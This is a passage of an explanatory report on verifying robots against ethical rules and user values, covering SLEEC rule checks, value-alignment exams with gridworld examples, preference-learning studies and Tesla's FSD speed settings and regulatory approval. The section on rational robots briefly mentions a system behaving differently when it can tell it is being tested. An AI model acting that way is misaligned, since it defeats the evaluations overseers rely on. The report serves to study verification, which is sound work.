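The remaining two checks look for excessive restrictions and missing ones, and both require people to supply more than the rules. To check for excessive restrictions, people describe a behaviour *p* that the robot must be able to carry out. The rules are too restrictive if *L*(*R*) shares no traces with *L*(*p*), the set of traces that contain this behaviour. In one example, the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It must therefore leave within 25 minutes of the fall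 and cannot stay with the user for the half hour that the designers wanted.

For the second, people describe a behaviour *c* that worries them, and the rules are insufficient if any trace in *L*(*R*) contains it. Feng and colleagues show that a rule to open the curtains on request "unless" the user is undressed fails this check. The rule stops applying when she is undressed, so a robot that opened the curtains anyway would break no rule. The rule's author probably meant to forbid opening the curtains in that case, but only removed the duty to open them.

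*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes the tool that runs these checks. The tool translates the rules into a logical formula and searches for a trace that satisfies it. If no such trace exists, the search produces a proof, which the tool uses to show which rules are responsible, in terms meant for people who don't program. A second tool checks pairs of rules for conflicts and redundancies using a model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence of events.

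Feng and colleagues tried their method on 233 rules in nine case studies, including care robots, factory robots and drones that look for diseased trees. Eight people with technical and non-technical backgrounds wrote the rules. Teams of ethicists, lawyers, philosophers, psychologists, safety analysts and engineers then used the tool to examine and repair them, and found 62 issues, about one for every four rules. Qualified people evidently often write rules that are not compatible or leave gaps. Not every issue is dangerous, since a redundant rule may only give people more to review. The count also depends on which concerns the teams entered, because the software cannot search for a missing case that nobody has described.

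### Checking the design against the rules

Once the rules are consistent, engineers can use formal verification to check whether the robot's design obeys them. They model the robot's possible states and the events that move it between them, and a model checker searches for a sequence of events that breaks a rule. If it finds one, engineers can follow this counterexample step by step.

Calinescu and colleagues give an example for a design in which the robot tends to finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The robot is fetching ingredients when the user falls. It takes three minutes to abandon the errand, then two more to get the user's agreement and call for help. The call comes after five minutes, but the rule allows only four. Ordinary tests would reveal this fault only if a tester happened to stage a fall during that errand.

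After a model passes the check, someone still has to turn it into a working robot. Software can generate code from the verified model, and engineers can install the rules as guardrails that block forbidden actions while the robot runs. Mistakes can enter at this stage. For example, Calinescu and colleagues write that the guardrail for the revised fall rule prevents a call unless the user agrees or a more urgent trigger applies, but they omit the condition that the user be responsive. A programmer who followed that sentence literally would again forbid the call for an unconscious man.

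Calinescu and colleagues recommend cancelling a project before that point if the people involved cannot agree on the rules, or if the robot would need an ability that nobody can build or afford. They count such a cancellation as a success of the method.

### Different methods for different layers

SLEEC rules cover only some of a care robot's decisions. Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system into three layers and ask how an authority could gain confidence in each. The reactions layer handles fast physical control, like an aircraft's autopilot. The rules layer applies explicit instructions in normal situations. The principles layer takes over when no rule fits or when following a rule would do harm, and it corresponds to what pilots call airmanship.

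| Layer | Example in a care robot | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Slowing its arm as it nears a shoulder | Testing and simulation; mathematical proof that the control system is stable; model checking of simplified versions |
| Rules | Calling for help after a fall | Model checking; proof; automated search of the code for common errors; monitoring during use; testing |
| Principles | Deciding what to do when the phone line is dead | Model checking, if the program represents its reasoning explicitly; a monitor that can veto actions |

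Model checking suits the rules layer because its rules concern distinct events, such as whether an alarm has sounded. An arm's movement is continuous, so checking it requires either specialised techniques or a simplified model that leaves out much of the physics. Monitoring during use checks the real robot instead of a model, but it detects a violation only as it happens, which is too late if the violation is dropping someone.

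The principles layer is the hardest to certify, and in 2020 Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing it. They cite early work on pilotless aircraft in which researchers ranked possible outcomes and verified that the program followed the ranking when it chose. An authority could certify such a program by approving the ranking, but it would have to accept that the machine may break rules the authority has approved.

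Writing exceptions in advance moves decisions from the principles layer into the rules layer, where a computer can check them. Designers could decide beforehand how the robot should handle a smoke alarm during a refused call, instead of leaving it to resolve the dilemma on the spot. There will always be some conflicts that designers do not foresee.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof about the fall rule assumes that the robot has correct information about whether the user has agreed, which the model represents as true or false. In a real flat, the robot has to infer this from the voice of someone who may be lying face down with the television on. If its speech recognition mistakes a groan for "no" in one fall out of twenty, the robot fails to call when it should, even though the proof remains valid. Fisher and colleagues describe model checking as "garbage-in, garbage-out" for this reason.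 Speech recognition and fall detection usually rely on software trained on examples, and only tests with real people can show how often it is wrong.

Engineers must also decide how long a person's consent lasts, and the rules may not specify this. Calinescu and colleagues note that consent may need renewing only after days or weeks, while a robot's sensors update several times a second. Reassessment is another problem if the robot learns new behaviour in the home, as it is for cars. According to Fisher and colleagues, someone must either take the robot out of service to check what it has learned or find a method fast enough to check it during use.

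A set of rules can also be consistent but wrong. For example, a single rule that the robot must never call for help has no conflicts or redundancy. The software would flag it only if someone had listed calling for help among the things the robot must be able to do. A robot that obeyed the rule would pass verification, and only validation could expose the mistake. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translates SLEEC rules into a form that standard reasoning software can use on robots, likewise says that the whole system still needs an ethical review.

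### The user's wishes as an exception

The user of this robot doesn't write its rules, though she may belong to the group that does. The rule for calling help is the same for everyone, but it includes the user's wishes as a condition. The robot must call for help unless she is responsive and does not agree. Identical robots can therefore behave differently for different users. An assessor can still check the design once for all of them, because the model checker explores both the case where the user agrees and the case where she doesn't.

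The drawback is that the user can choose only where the rules allow it. One of the dressing robot's rules selects clothes according to cultural preference "unless the user advises otherwise", so she makes the final decision. The smoke rule has no exception, which is easy to defend in a block of flats because a fire threatens neighbours who never agreed to the risk. The curtain rule is harder to justify because it overrides her in a matter that mostly concerns her.

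A choice that the user can change at any time also needs checking. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system that is monitoring a patient's vital signs outdoors when a new consent setting takes effect that permits only partial tracking. One rule now forbids the system to continue and another requires it to, so the controller gets stuck. The conflict exists only because the patient can change the setting, and the designers have to decide beforehand whether the monitoring or the new setting takes priority. More generally, Calinescu and colleagues think nobody yet knows how to let a robot adapt to preferences that emerge only in use while keeping the guarantees proved before it was sold.

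### What the safety standard requires

SLEEC rules are a research method, and a manufacturer that wants to sell a care robot will more likely start with ISO 13482. The standard's first edition, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers robots that fetch and carry, physically assist people or transport them. It lists the hazards of using these robots and sets requirements for inherently safe design, protective measures and information for the user. A manufacturer might, for example, limit the strength of an arm, add a sensor that stops it on contact and state in the manual how much it can lift. The requirements also apply to tasks in which the robot touches people.

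The draft revision extends the standard from personal care robots to service robots in homes and businesses. It also gives more information on functional safety, meaning the reliability of the control functions that prevent harm. BSI, the British standards body, says the draft is not intended to cover industrial or medical uses. The medical exclusion could matter a great deal for a robot that watches for falls, because Fisher and colleagues found that authorities sometimes treat home robots as medical devices, especially if they monitor health. Authorities sometimes treat them instead as industrial robots or ordinary electrical goods.

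Neither edition's stated scope mentions whether a robot should respect a refusal of help, or for how long. A manufacturer could bring the question under the standard by listing a missed emergency call among the hazards caused by a robot's wrong decisions. It could then offer a checked set of SLEEC rules as part of its evidence that the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, the manufacturer chooses how long the robot respects a refusal, no assessor has to examine that choice, and the user may discover it only after a fall. The user can settle more ordinary matters, such as when the robot reminds her to eat or which clothes it brings, with whatever settings the manufacturer provides.

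## Testing a robot against one person's values

A care robot's settings may not suit the person who buys it, and she usually finds out by living with it. But a month could pass without a visitor, a spill or a fall, leaving her unsure how the robot would handle them. Brown and colleagues aimed to replace this trial period with a short exam. Their 2021 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning works out when a few questions can show that a robot will act on one person's values in every situation, and when they cannot.

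### The definition of alignment

The method treats the robot's world as a collection of states. The value of a policy π from a state *s*, written V^π(*s*), is the total reward that the person can expect if the robot starts there and follows π. The best achievable value, V\*(*s*), is the most that any policy could earn her from the same start. A policy is ε-aligned with her if, for every state *s*,

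V\*(*s*) − V^π(*s*) ≤ ε.

The tolerance ε is the largest loss she will accept from any starting state, measured in her own points. A robot that acts perfectly from 999 states and loses her 100 points from the thousandth has an average loss of only 0.1, but it is ε-aligned only if ε is at least 100. If ε is zero, the robot must do as well as possible from every state, which Brown and colleagues call exact alignment.

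An examiner could check this by working out what the robot does from every state, but in a realistic world that would take far too long. Brown and colleagues shorten the job with two assumptions. The first is that the robot is rational, meaning that it has its own reward function and always acts optimally under it. The second is that the robot's reward function and the person's are weighted sums of the same features, such as whether a cell contains land or water. The examiner then only has to compare two short lists of weights.

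### Five routes across an island

In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to cross an island without ending up in the water. The idea comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of test problems set on grids of cells. The person's weights are 50 for the goal, −1 for each land cell and −50 for each water cell. For simplicity, suppose the robot has only five routes to choose from and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Robot X's weights are 50, −30 and −50, and robot Y's are 50, −1 and −10.

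| Route | Cells | Person's score | Robot X's score | Robot Y's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | goal, 3 land | 47 | −40 | 47 |
| B | goal, 1 land, 1 water | −1 | −30 | 39 |
| C | goal, 5 land | 45 | −100 | 45 |
| D | goal, 1 land, 2 water | −51 | −80 | 29 |
| E | 4 land, never reaches the goal | −4 | −120 | −4 |

The person wants route A. Robot X penalizes land so heavily that it wades along route B, which loses her 48 points. Robot Y takes route A.

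An examiner who knows a robot's weights doesn't need the whole table to tell them apart. Route A has two more land cells than route B and one fewer water cell, so a robot scores A above B exactly when

2*w*(land) − *w*(water) > 0.

The left-hand side is 48 for the person, 8 for robot Y and −10 for robot X. The inequality divides the space of all possible weights in two, and the half where it holds is called a half-space. Comparing A with C gives a second inequality, *w*(land) < 0, which a robot violates if it gets reward from walking itself. Comparing A with E gives a third, *w*(goal) > *w*(land), which rules out robots that weight walking on land above reaching the goal.

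Route D gives a fourth inequality, *w*(land) > *w*(water), but the examiner can leave it out. It is the sum of the inequalities from B and C (with the one from C written as −*w*(land) > 0), so any robot that satisfies those two also satisfies it. A large world produces many inequalities, but linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the ones that follow from the rest, and the examiner can drop them to keep the exam short.

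In the general version, the examiner compares actions instead of routes. Let Φ(*s*, *a*) be the amounts of each feature that the robot can expect to collect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows the person's best policy. For every state, every best action *a* and every worse action *b*, the robot's weights *w′* must satisfy

*w′* · (Φ(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*, *b*)) > 0.

Brown and colleagues prove that a rational robot is exactly aligned if all of these hold. The robot fails if even one doesn't.

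Robot Y passes even though it gives water only a fifth of the penalty that the person does. This is by design, because the exam tests what the robot will do, and on this island robot Y does what she wants. Passing here doesn't show that it would do so on other islands. Suppose the only dry route on another island crosses 20 land cells. The person would score that route 30 and the wet route −1, so she would prefer to stay dry. Robot Y would score the dry route 30 and the wet route 39, so it would go into the water.

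### Four kinds of question

Brown and colleagues show that an examiner can run this test with any of four kinds of question. Most directly, the examiner can ask the robot for its weights and put them into the inequalities. If the robot can only rate particular states, the examiner asks for enough ratings to solve for the weights. On the island, ratings for one goal cell, one land cell and one water cell are enough.

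A robot may instead report the expected total reward from a given state or action. The examiner can recover the weights by subtracting one total from another. If robot Y reports 49 points from the land cell beside the goal and 48 from the land cell before it, a land cell must be worth −1.

The last kind of question asks which of two routes the robot would take, such as A or B. From each answer, the examiner learns whether the robot's weights satisfy one inequality, but not the weights themselves. On the island, three such questions, comparing A with B, C and E, are enough for the test. This kind is probably the most useful in practice, because a person can answer the same questions without putting numbers on her values.

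### When the examiner can only see actions

Many robots cannot answer any of these questions, so the examiner can only put them in a situation and see what they do. The paper offers three heuristics for choosing which situations to try with such robots.

The first method finds critical states, where the person's best action is better than the average action by more than a chosen threshold. A cell on the shoreline would qualify, since one wrong step from it loses 50 points, while a cell in the middle of a meadow might not. Lowering the threshold makes the test longer but leaves fewer situations untested.

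The second test borrows from machine teaching, the study of how to choose the best examples for a learner. An algorithm picks the demonstrations that would teach the person's reward function most efficiently, and the examiner checks the robot's action in each state along them. The third test uses the inequalities that remain after the redundant ones are removed, and checks the robot only in the states they came from. It needs few questions but is only an approximation, because an action shows which option the robot ranks highest, not whether every inequality holds.

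All three can produce a false pass, where the test accepts a robot it should have rejected. Brown and colleagues prove that the problem has no general solution if the robot is a black box, meaning that the examiner knows nothing about how it chooses. If an exam leaves out even one state where the choice of action matters, a robot could act perfectly in every state on the exam and disastrously in the missing one, and its answers would be identical to those of an aligned robot. No finite exam is enough if the world has infinitely many such states.

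Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reports a similar but broader result by Agarwal, that finite observations cannot in general certify an alignment property over an open-ended range of inputs. Großmann adds that these are worst-case results and that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. Brown and colleagues' inequalities are a good example, since they assume a rational robot with known features, which lets a tester draw some conclusions about untested states from a few answers.

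### Two environments that cover all the others

Under the same assumption of rationality, the paper proves that an examiner who can design the test environments needs only two to check whether a robot is ε-aligned in every environment with the same states and rewards, even if the available actions and their effects differ.

Lotteries show how two environments could be enough. On the person's scale, the goal is worth 50 and water −50, so land at −1 lies 49% of the way up from the worst to the best. In the first environment, the robot can either stay on land permanently or take a lottery with a 48% chance of staying at the goal and a 52% chance of staying in the water. The lottery is worth −2 per step to her, so she would stay on land. In the second environment, the chance of the goal is 50%, which makes the lottery worth 0, so she would take it. A rational robot that makes both choices must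 place land between 48% and 50% of the way up its own scale. Robot Y places it at 15%, so it takes the first lottery and fails. It should fail, because it would wade across the larger island.

With a suitable pair of lotteries for every state, the examiner knows the robot's reward function to within an error of δ. A rational robot can then leave the person worse off by at most 2δ/(1 − γ) in any environment, where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. In this example δ is 1 point, so with γ at 0.9 the loss is at most 20 points. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 point, the examiner would need lotteries twenty times closer together.

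The test uses two environments, but the examiner has to know what the robot would do in every state of each, which can still mean a great many answers. Nobody could build such lotteries out of real ponds, so the robot would have to face them in simulation, and the result would depend on the robot planning there as it does in the real world.

### What a safety norm costs a user

The exam so far has involved one person and a robot. Suppose an authority now forbids robots to enter the water, because wet wheels leave a slippery trail on a path that the neighbours use. The person loses nothing under this norm, since she wanted route A anyway.

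Another user barely minds water and has weights of 50, −1 and −0.5. She scores route B at 48.5 and route A at 47. A certified robot has to take route A, which scores 1.5 points lower per trip, so it fails her test for any ε below 1.5. The failure doesn't mean the robot is faulty, because no robot that obeys the norm could score higher with her.

A single figure for her loss can therefore mislead her about the cause. It is more informative to split it in two. If V\*ₙ is the best value that any policy can achieve while obeying the norm, then

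V\* − V^π = (V\* − V\*ₙ) + (V\*ₙ − V^π).

The first bracket is what this user loses because of the norm, and the second is what she loses because the robot itself fits her values imperfectly. Suppose a certified robot takes route C, which she scores 45. She loses 3.5 points, 1.5 because of the norm and 2 because of the robot. A different robot could recover the 2 points, but recovering the other 1.5 would require a different norm.

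The norm exists to prevent neighbours' broken wrists, which her reward function doesn't include, so her loss of 1.5 points doesn't show that the norm is bad. The figure is useful for comparing norms that protect the neighbours equally well. If the authority let robots enter the water as long as they dried their wheels afterwards, and drying them was worth −0.5 to her, route B would score 48 and she would lose only half a point.

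Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, make the opposite comparison with a formula that measures how well a norm serves a given value. The formula averages how much better or worse each step is for that value, across every path the world can take under the norm. In their example, a car that always drives slowly stays safe and scores 0 for safety, while a car that may drive fast when conditions are safe scores about −0.22. They don't calculate scores for efficiency, where the order might well reverse. The formula treats all paths as equally likely, and Barez and Torr say that nobody has validated it empirically.

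Evidence on the two halves of the loss also comes from different kinds of experiment. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of research on robots that handle objects, separates evidence that a robot obeys hard limits from evidence that its behaviour has moved towards what people prefer. One system in the second group learned from people's preferences between whole trajectories, and its developers reported fewer collisions. Fewer collisions make a robot safer, but reducing violations is not enough to meet a norm against entering the water, which allows none.

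### The driving experiment and its reproduction

Few people could state their values as three numbers, so Brown and colleagues also designed a test that doesn't need a written reward function. They used a simulated car that shares the road with another vehicle. The person compares pairs of short drives and says which she prefers. Each answer gives an inequality on the weights she places on features such as speed and distance from the other car. An algorithm keeps the comparisons that help separate aligned cars from misaligned ones, and a candidate car must rank those pairs as she did to pass.

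When a computer simulated a user's answers from a known reward function, the exam was up to 100% accurate, and one version classified every car correctly with only six questions. In a pilot with human labels, accuracy fell to 72%.

The 72% figure is weak evidence either way, because it comes from a pilot and because accuracy depends on the mix of cars. If 72% of the candidates were misaligned, an examiner who failed every one without asking anything would be right 72% of the time. A buyer would care most about false passes, because accepting a bad car could be much worse for her than missing out on a good one. The simulated result shows that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold, and the drop to 72% suggests that it is most likely to fail on human answers.

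Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022), in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, rebuilt the method from scratch in about two months, with help from the original team by email. They report high accuracy and low rates of false passes and false rejections, with few questions. They also extended the original work by giving the robot more actions and by using rewards that were not simple weighted sums of features. The results with those rewards are reassuring about the linear assumption, which looked like one of the more fragile ones. However, all the experiments they describe use gridworlds, so the result with real people still depends on the pilot.

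### Scores instead of pass or fail

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, criticise Brown and colleagues' test because it gives only a pass or a fail and looks only at the best policy. Their alternative is a score between −1 and 1. A person ranks a set of trajectories, a candidate reward function ranks the same set, and the score measures how well the rankings agree. Without ties it is

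(*P* − *Q*) / (*P* + *Q*),

where *P* is the number of pairs that both put in the same order and *Q* is the number that they put in opposite orders.

The five island routes make ten pairs. Robot X agrees with the person on six and disagrees on four, which gives a score of 0.2. Robot Y agrees on nine and scores 0.8. They disagree on the tenth because Robot Y prefers wading through two water cells to never arriving, and the person prefers the reverse. The exam doesn't test this disagreement because a rational robot with route A available will never take either of those routes. The score does include it, and the disagreement could matter a lot if routes A, B and C are all closed.

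Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 people who design reward functions for a living or for research. Participants were 41% more successful at choosing reward functions that led to good behaviour when they had the score, and 82% preferred having it. They were specialists working on a small test problem, so the study is weak evidence about whether an owner could use such a score at home.

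*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, 2022) has the robot assess itself. The robot watches a person demonstrate a task, infers which reward functions could explain the person's actions, and calculates an upper bound on its loss that holds with high confidence. If the bound is too high, it asks for another demonstration, preferably from the state that would teach it the most. In a user study, robots reached the performance people had asked for without needing many demonstrations or perfect ones. This gives the owner something like ε without a separate test, but the robot is evaluating itself, and its bound is only as good as its assumptions about how people demonstrate tasks.

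### A rational robot

The exam is powerful mainly because it assumes that the robot acts optimally under its own weights. A robot could report exactly the person's weights but have a poor planner that misjudges the shoreline. It would pass every question about weights and still roll into the water. The examiner can catch this only by watching the robot act, which is again subject to the limits on black-box testing.

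The assumption is harder to defend for modern robots. The vision-language models that Han and colleagues tested as household planners have no list of preference weights for an examiner to request. They can answer questions about preferences, but their answers in a test may not match what they do in a kitchen. A system might also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested, a problem that *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) analyses for language models.

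### Features that the robot and the person share

The second assumption is that the robot's reward depends on the same things as the person's. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2024) gives an example in which a self-driving car learns from recordings where the driver always stops for people walking dogs, and no dog appears alone. The driver could be stopping for pedestrians, only for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for every object, including a plastic bag. Reward functions based on these rules all fit the recorded drives, but the first two would not make the car stop for a stray dog.

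All four would pass an exam that used only situations like those in the recordings. Mahmud and colleagues suggest also asking the car to explain its reward. If the explanation attributes the importance of a scene with a pedestrian and two dogs mostly to the combination and hardly at all to the dogs, a human critic can spot the problem before the car meets a dog with no pedestrian nearby. The critic has to recognise a bad explanation but doesn't need to foresee that situation. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, they calculate that each ranked pair of explanations halves the remaining ambiguity on average, so about seven pairs remove 99% of it.

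Explanations help less when the robot's features leave out something the user cares about. A robot that cannot distinguish unread letters from waste paper has no weight for unread letters, so the examiner cannot compare its weight with the user's. The robot could therefore satisfy every inequality and still throw away her unread letters.

### Preferences that stay the same

An exam result applies to the values the person had when she took part. In the island example, with land at −1, she prefers route A to route B as long as her weight for water is below −2. That weight could change from −50 to −3 and robot Y would still pass. At −0.5, she would prefer route B and robot Y would fail. A good exam would report how close her values are to the point where the result would change, so that she knows how soon to repeat the exam.

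Großmann raises the possibility that a system can change the values by which people judge it. An owner whose robot comes into the bedroom unasked may stop minding after a year. If she then repeats the exam, the robot that failed the first time will pass without having changed. It is hard to say whether this is an improvement, because people get used to harmless things but also to things they would have been right to refuse. The mathematics cannot distinguish the two cases because it uses her current reward function as the standard. Keeping her original answers would at least let her, or someone who looks after her interests, see what has changed.

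### Answers that are honest and accurate

The exam also depends on the person's answers reflecting what she wants, but people misread questions and get tired. If she has an independent 5% chance of answering each question wrong, a six-question exam has a 26% chance of containing at least one wrong answer, and a 20-question exam has a 64% chance. Because a robot has to satisfy every inequality, a single wrong answer can make a robot that suits her perfectly fail. A shorter exam gives her fewer chances to make a mistake, but it also provides fewer other answers that might reveal one.

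The user may also have reasons to hide some of her values from the examiner. For example, she may not admit that she wants her robot to listen to the neighbours through the wall. The exam would then find a robot that fits the values she stated, and she might be unhappy with it. This could be better for the neighbours, but a norm against eavesdropping would protect them more reliably than her reluctance to admit what she wants.

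*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes preferences easier to collect by having each user only label short clips of a robot's movement as good or bad. A handful of noisy labels is a poor basis for a reward function, so the method combines data from many users. It first learns to represent movements from everyone's clips, ignoring the labels. Then it repeats two steps, assigning each user to the group whose reward model best explains her labels and retraining each group's model mostly on its own members' labels. In simulated walking and running tasks with few and noisy labels, policies trained for these groups served users better than either a separate policy for each user or one policy for everybody.

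### Many users and one assessment

Kim and colleagues also form groups because somebody has to check every policy. Powered leg exoskeletons for medical use in the United States need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A company with 10,000 customers could not go through that 10,000 times, but it could do so for five policies and match each customer to the nearest one. The company chooses the number of groups and can use fewer where the rules are stricter. This works less well for people with unusual needs, since the nearest policy may still be far from what they want.

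A different solution is to build one policy that takes the user's preferences as an input. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes one humanoid robot policy that accepts weights for two competing objectives and another that accepts a limit on how hard the robot may push. Users can change these inputs without retraining. During training, the force limit varied between 5 and 15 newtons, roughly the weight of 0.5 to 1.5 kilograms. A safety standard could set a maximum within that range and let the user choose any lower limit. An assessor would then have to test the robot across the whole range of inputs, because a robot that is stable at one setting may not be at another.

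Current benchmarks cover only the simpler preferences. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026) checks in simulation whether a robot arm completes a task and also meets a stated preference. For example, if someone who likes to protect her table asks for a mug, the robot should put it on a coaster. The benchmark leaves out preferences that the robot would have to infer from past behaviour and those that a computer cannot score automatically. A request to leave letters alone "unless they look like adverts" would probably fall into the second group.

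*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) involved real users and assessed safety separately from fit with their preferences. Ten participants described in their own words how they wanted an assistive robot for people with paralysis to behave, and a language model turned their comments into decision trees that the robot could follow. Users then rated how well the result suited them, while clinicians separately rated whether it avoided physical and practical risks and whether it matched what the user had asked for. Both groups were positive. The headline figures, 86.7% for users and 90.0% for clinicians, measure how often two raters came within one point of each other on a five-point scale, not how high the ratings were. The users were also judging planned behaviour, and they may feel differently about it when the robot's arm is moving towards their face.

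## Tesla's user-set speed margin and the legal limit

Tesla sells a system that steers, accelerates and brakes on ordinary roads while a driver watches. It is called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, in the US and, since autumn 2026, Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Because it is supervised driver assistance, the UN regulation on driverless cars doesn't apply to it.

The system has personal settings that let a user change how it weighs goals such as speed, comfort or caution. Some of these settings have let drivers choose to have the car break traffic rules. That might suit a driver in a hurry, but the rules exist largely to protect people outside the car.

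### Rolling stops and the 2022 recall

In October 2020 Tesla sent a software update to a limited group of drivers testing an early version of FSD. It allowed their cars to roll through all-way stops, junctions where every road has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists the conditions. The function had to be enabled in the driver's profile, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Visibility had to be sufficient, and the car could not have detected any relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

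The recall report doesn't name the profiles that enabled rolling stops, and press accounts differ. Rappler mentions only "Assertive". *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs* (Stumpf, 2022) reports that both "Average" and "Assertive" came with a notice that the car "may perform rolling stops". Stumpf is probably right, since the article quotes the wording shown to drivers. If so, a driver could get rolling stops without choosing the most aggressive profile.

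NHTSA met Tesla twice in January 2022 to discuss the rolling-stop function. The day after the second meeting, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars by switching off the function with another software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by rolling stops. According to the report, the function could lead to more collisions, and Stumpf adds that most states require a full stop.

Tesla's conditions were fairly careful, but they depended on the car detecting everyone it needed to stop for. The rule that cars must stop for cyclists the system had detected would not have protected a cyclist hidden from the cameras. The recall also set a useful precedent, because Tesla had to treat the function as a safety defect even though drivers had chosen it and were legally responsible for the car.

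### "Mad Max" and the federal investigation

In October 2025 Tesla introduced a "Mad Max" profile in the United States. It drives faster and changes lanes more often than the "Hurry" profile. NHTSA asked Tesla for information about it. By then the agency had opened a wider investigation, PE25012, into traffic violations by cars using FSD.

NHTSA (2025) opened the investigation on 7 October, mainly because of reports that cars had driven through red lights or into lanes of oncoming traffic, rather than reports of speeding. It covered an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Investigators may consider other violations too, but NHTSA's December letter requesting information from Tesla defined the alleged defect in terms of traffic signals, signs and lane markings, without mentioning speed profiles.

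Six of the early reports described cars that entered a junction against a red light and crashed, and four of those crashes injured someone. Some of the cars had first stopped completely. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable fault. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there.

By December the agency had 62 complaints from the public, up from 44 in October, along with 14 crash reports from manufacturers and four media reports. These numbers don't measure how often the system breaks the law, because drivers may not report violations that cause no harm, and a count means little without the distance driven. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for monthly mileage with FSD on and off.

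It also asked whether an attentive driver could have intervened in each crash. This matters because Tesla's defence is that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to take over (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). Many drivers in the reported accidents said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically. A driver whose car is waiting at a red light may have very little time to react if it suddenly pulls away.

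NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave Tesla more time to answer NHTSA's information request, moving most of the deadlines from 19 January to 23 February. Tesla said that a keyword search had left 8,313 records for its staff to read, but that the search also returned many unrelated items, so the figure is not a count of violations. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion since. It has upgraded a separate investigation, into how FSD handles poor visibility, to an engineering analysis. That investigation involves nine crashes and one death.

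### The Dutch approval

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's system on 10 April 2026 after examining it for more than 18 months. Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, who runs RDW's type approvals, stressed in Reuters' *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026) that the system was driver assistance despite its name. RDW says drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep their eyes on the road, and sensors check that they do. If a driver keeps ignoring the warnings, the system becomes unavailable for a time.

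The approval relied on Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation, which UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* (2026) describes as an exemption for new technologies that do not comply with existing rules. The approval was valid only in the Netherlands at first, though other EU countries could choose to recognise it. One departure from existing rules concerned speed. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, says the car may adapt its speed to other traffic when the limit it has detected is uncertain or inaccurate.

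Drivers could also set a margin that let the car exceed the limit it had recognised by up to 50%, according to UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe*, which relays the news site Electrek's account of an RDW notice. A car could therefore do 150 km/h where the limit was 100, or 45 where it was 30. RDW gave safety and traffic flow as the reasons for the margin.

### Tesla's part in its own assessment

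Tesla supplied much of the evidence for its own approval. RDW defended its independence after the Dutch parliament discussed the approval in June. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says the authority carried out more than 1,000 of its own test runs, over more than 3,000 hours, on test tracks and public roads. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe. Tesla collected and analysed data, and RDW checked whether the data were complete and accurate and had its own experts review the statistics.

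These checks are substantial, but they leave the applicant some influence. A reviewer who starts from a company's analysis may find errors in it without asking whether a different analysis would have been better. Outsiders can't easily judge this because RDW withholds some information as commercially sensitive.

RDW did choose a sensible comparison, between test cars with FSD and the latest Tesla models without it. Tesla's publicity in the United States has used weaker comparisons, according to a June 2026 letter to NHTSA from two senators, which relies largely on a Reuters investigation (Senator Markey's office, 2026). The senators say Tesla compared its own crashes in which an airbag inflated with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which include many milder ones. They say it also compared its cars with the whole American fleet, which is much older. Either choice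 would make FSD look safer than it is.

The Dutch comparison avoids the problem of older cars, but it could still favour the system if the people supervising the test cars were more attentive than ordinary owners. The published results also don't separate speed settings, so they don't show how safe the car is when a driver uses the full margin.

RDW also reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". By the calculation used for driverless fleets, 24 million kilometres without an event shows only that the event probably happens less than once every 8 million kilometres. Human drivers in Britain cover roughly 300 million kilometres per death, so the Dutch record is almost no evidence about the rate of deaths. It could be better evidence about minor crashes, depending on what RDW counts as relevant.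 The record also measures the car and its driver together.

In its April notice, RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because it monitors the driver so strictly. In its June explanation, RDW claimed only that the system was "at least as safe". The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, had written to RDW within a week of the approval. In *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), it singled out the claim that correct use of the system benefits road safety.

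Tesla also applied public pressure. In November 2025 it posted about the application on X, and RDW (2025) replied that the two had agreed on a schedule for Tesla to demonstrate compliance in February, but that it was uncertain whether Tesla would meet it. When Tesla later named another expected approval date, RDW again responded in public. The approval came later than Tesla had first announced, which suggests that the pressure did not fully determine the timetable, but the delay doesn't show how much Tesla shaped the evidence.

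### From 50% to 10%

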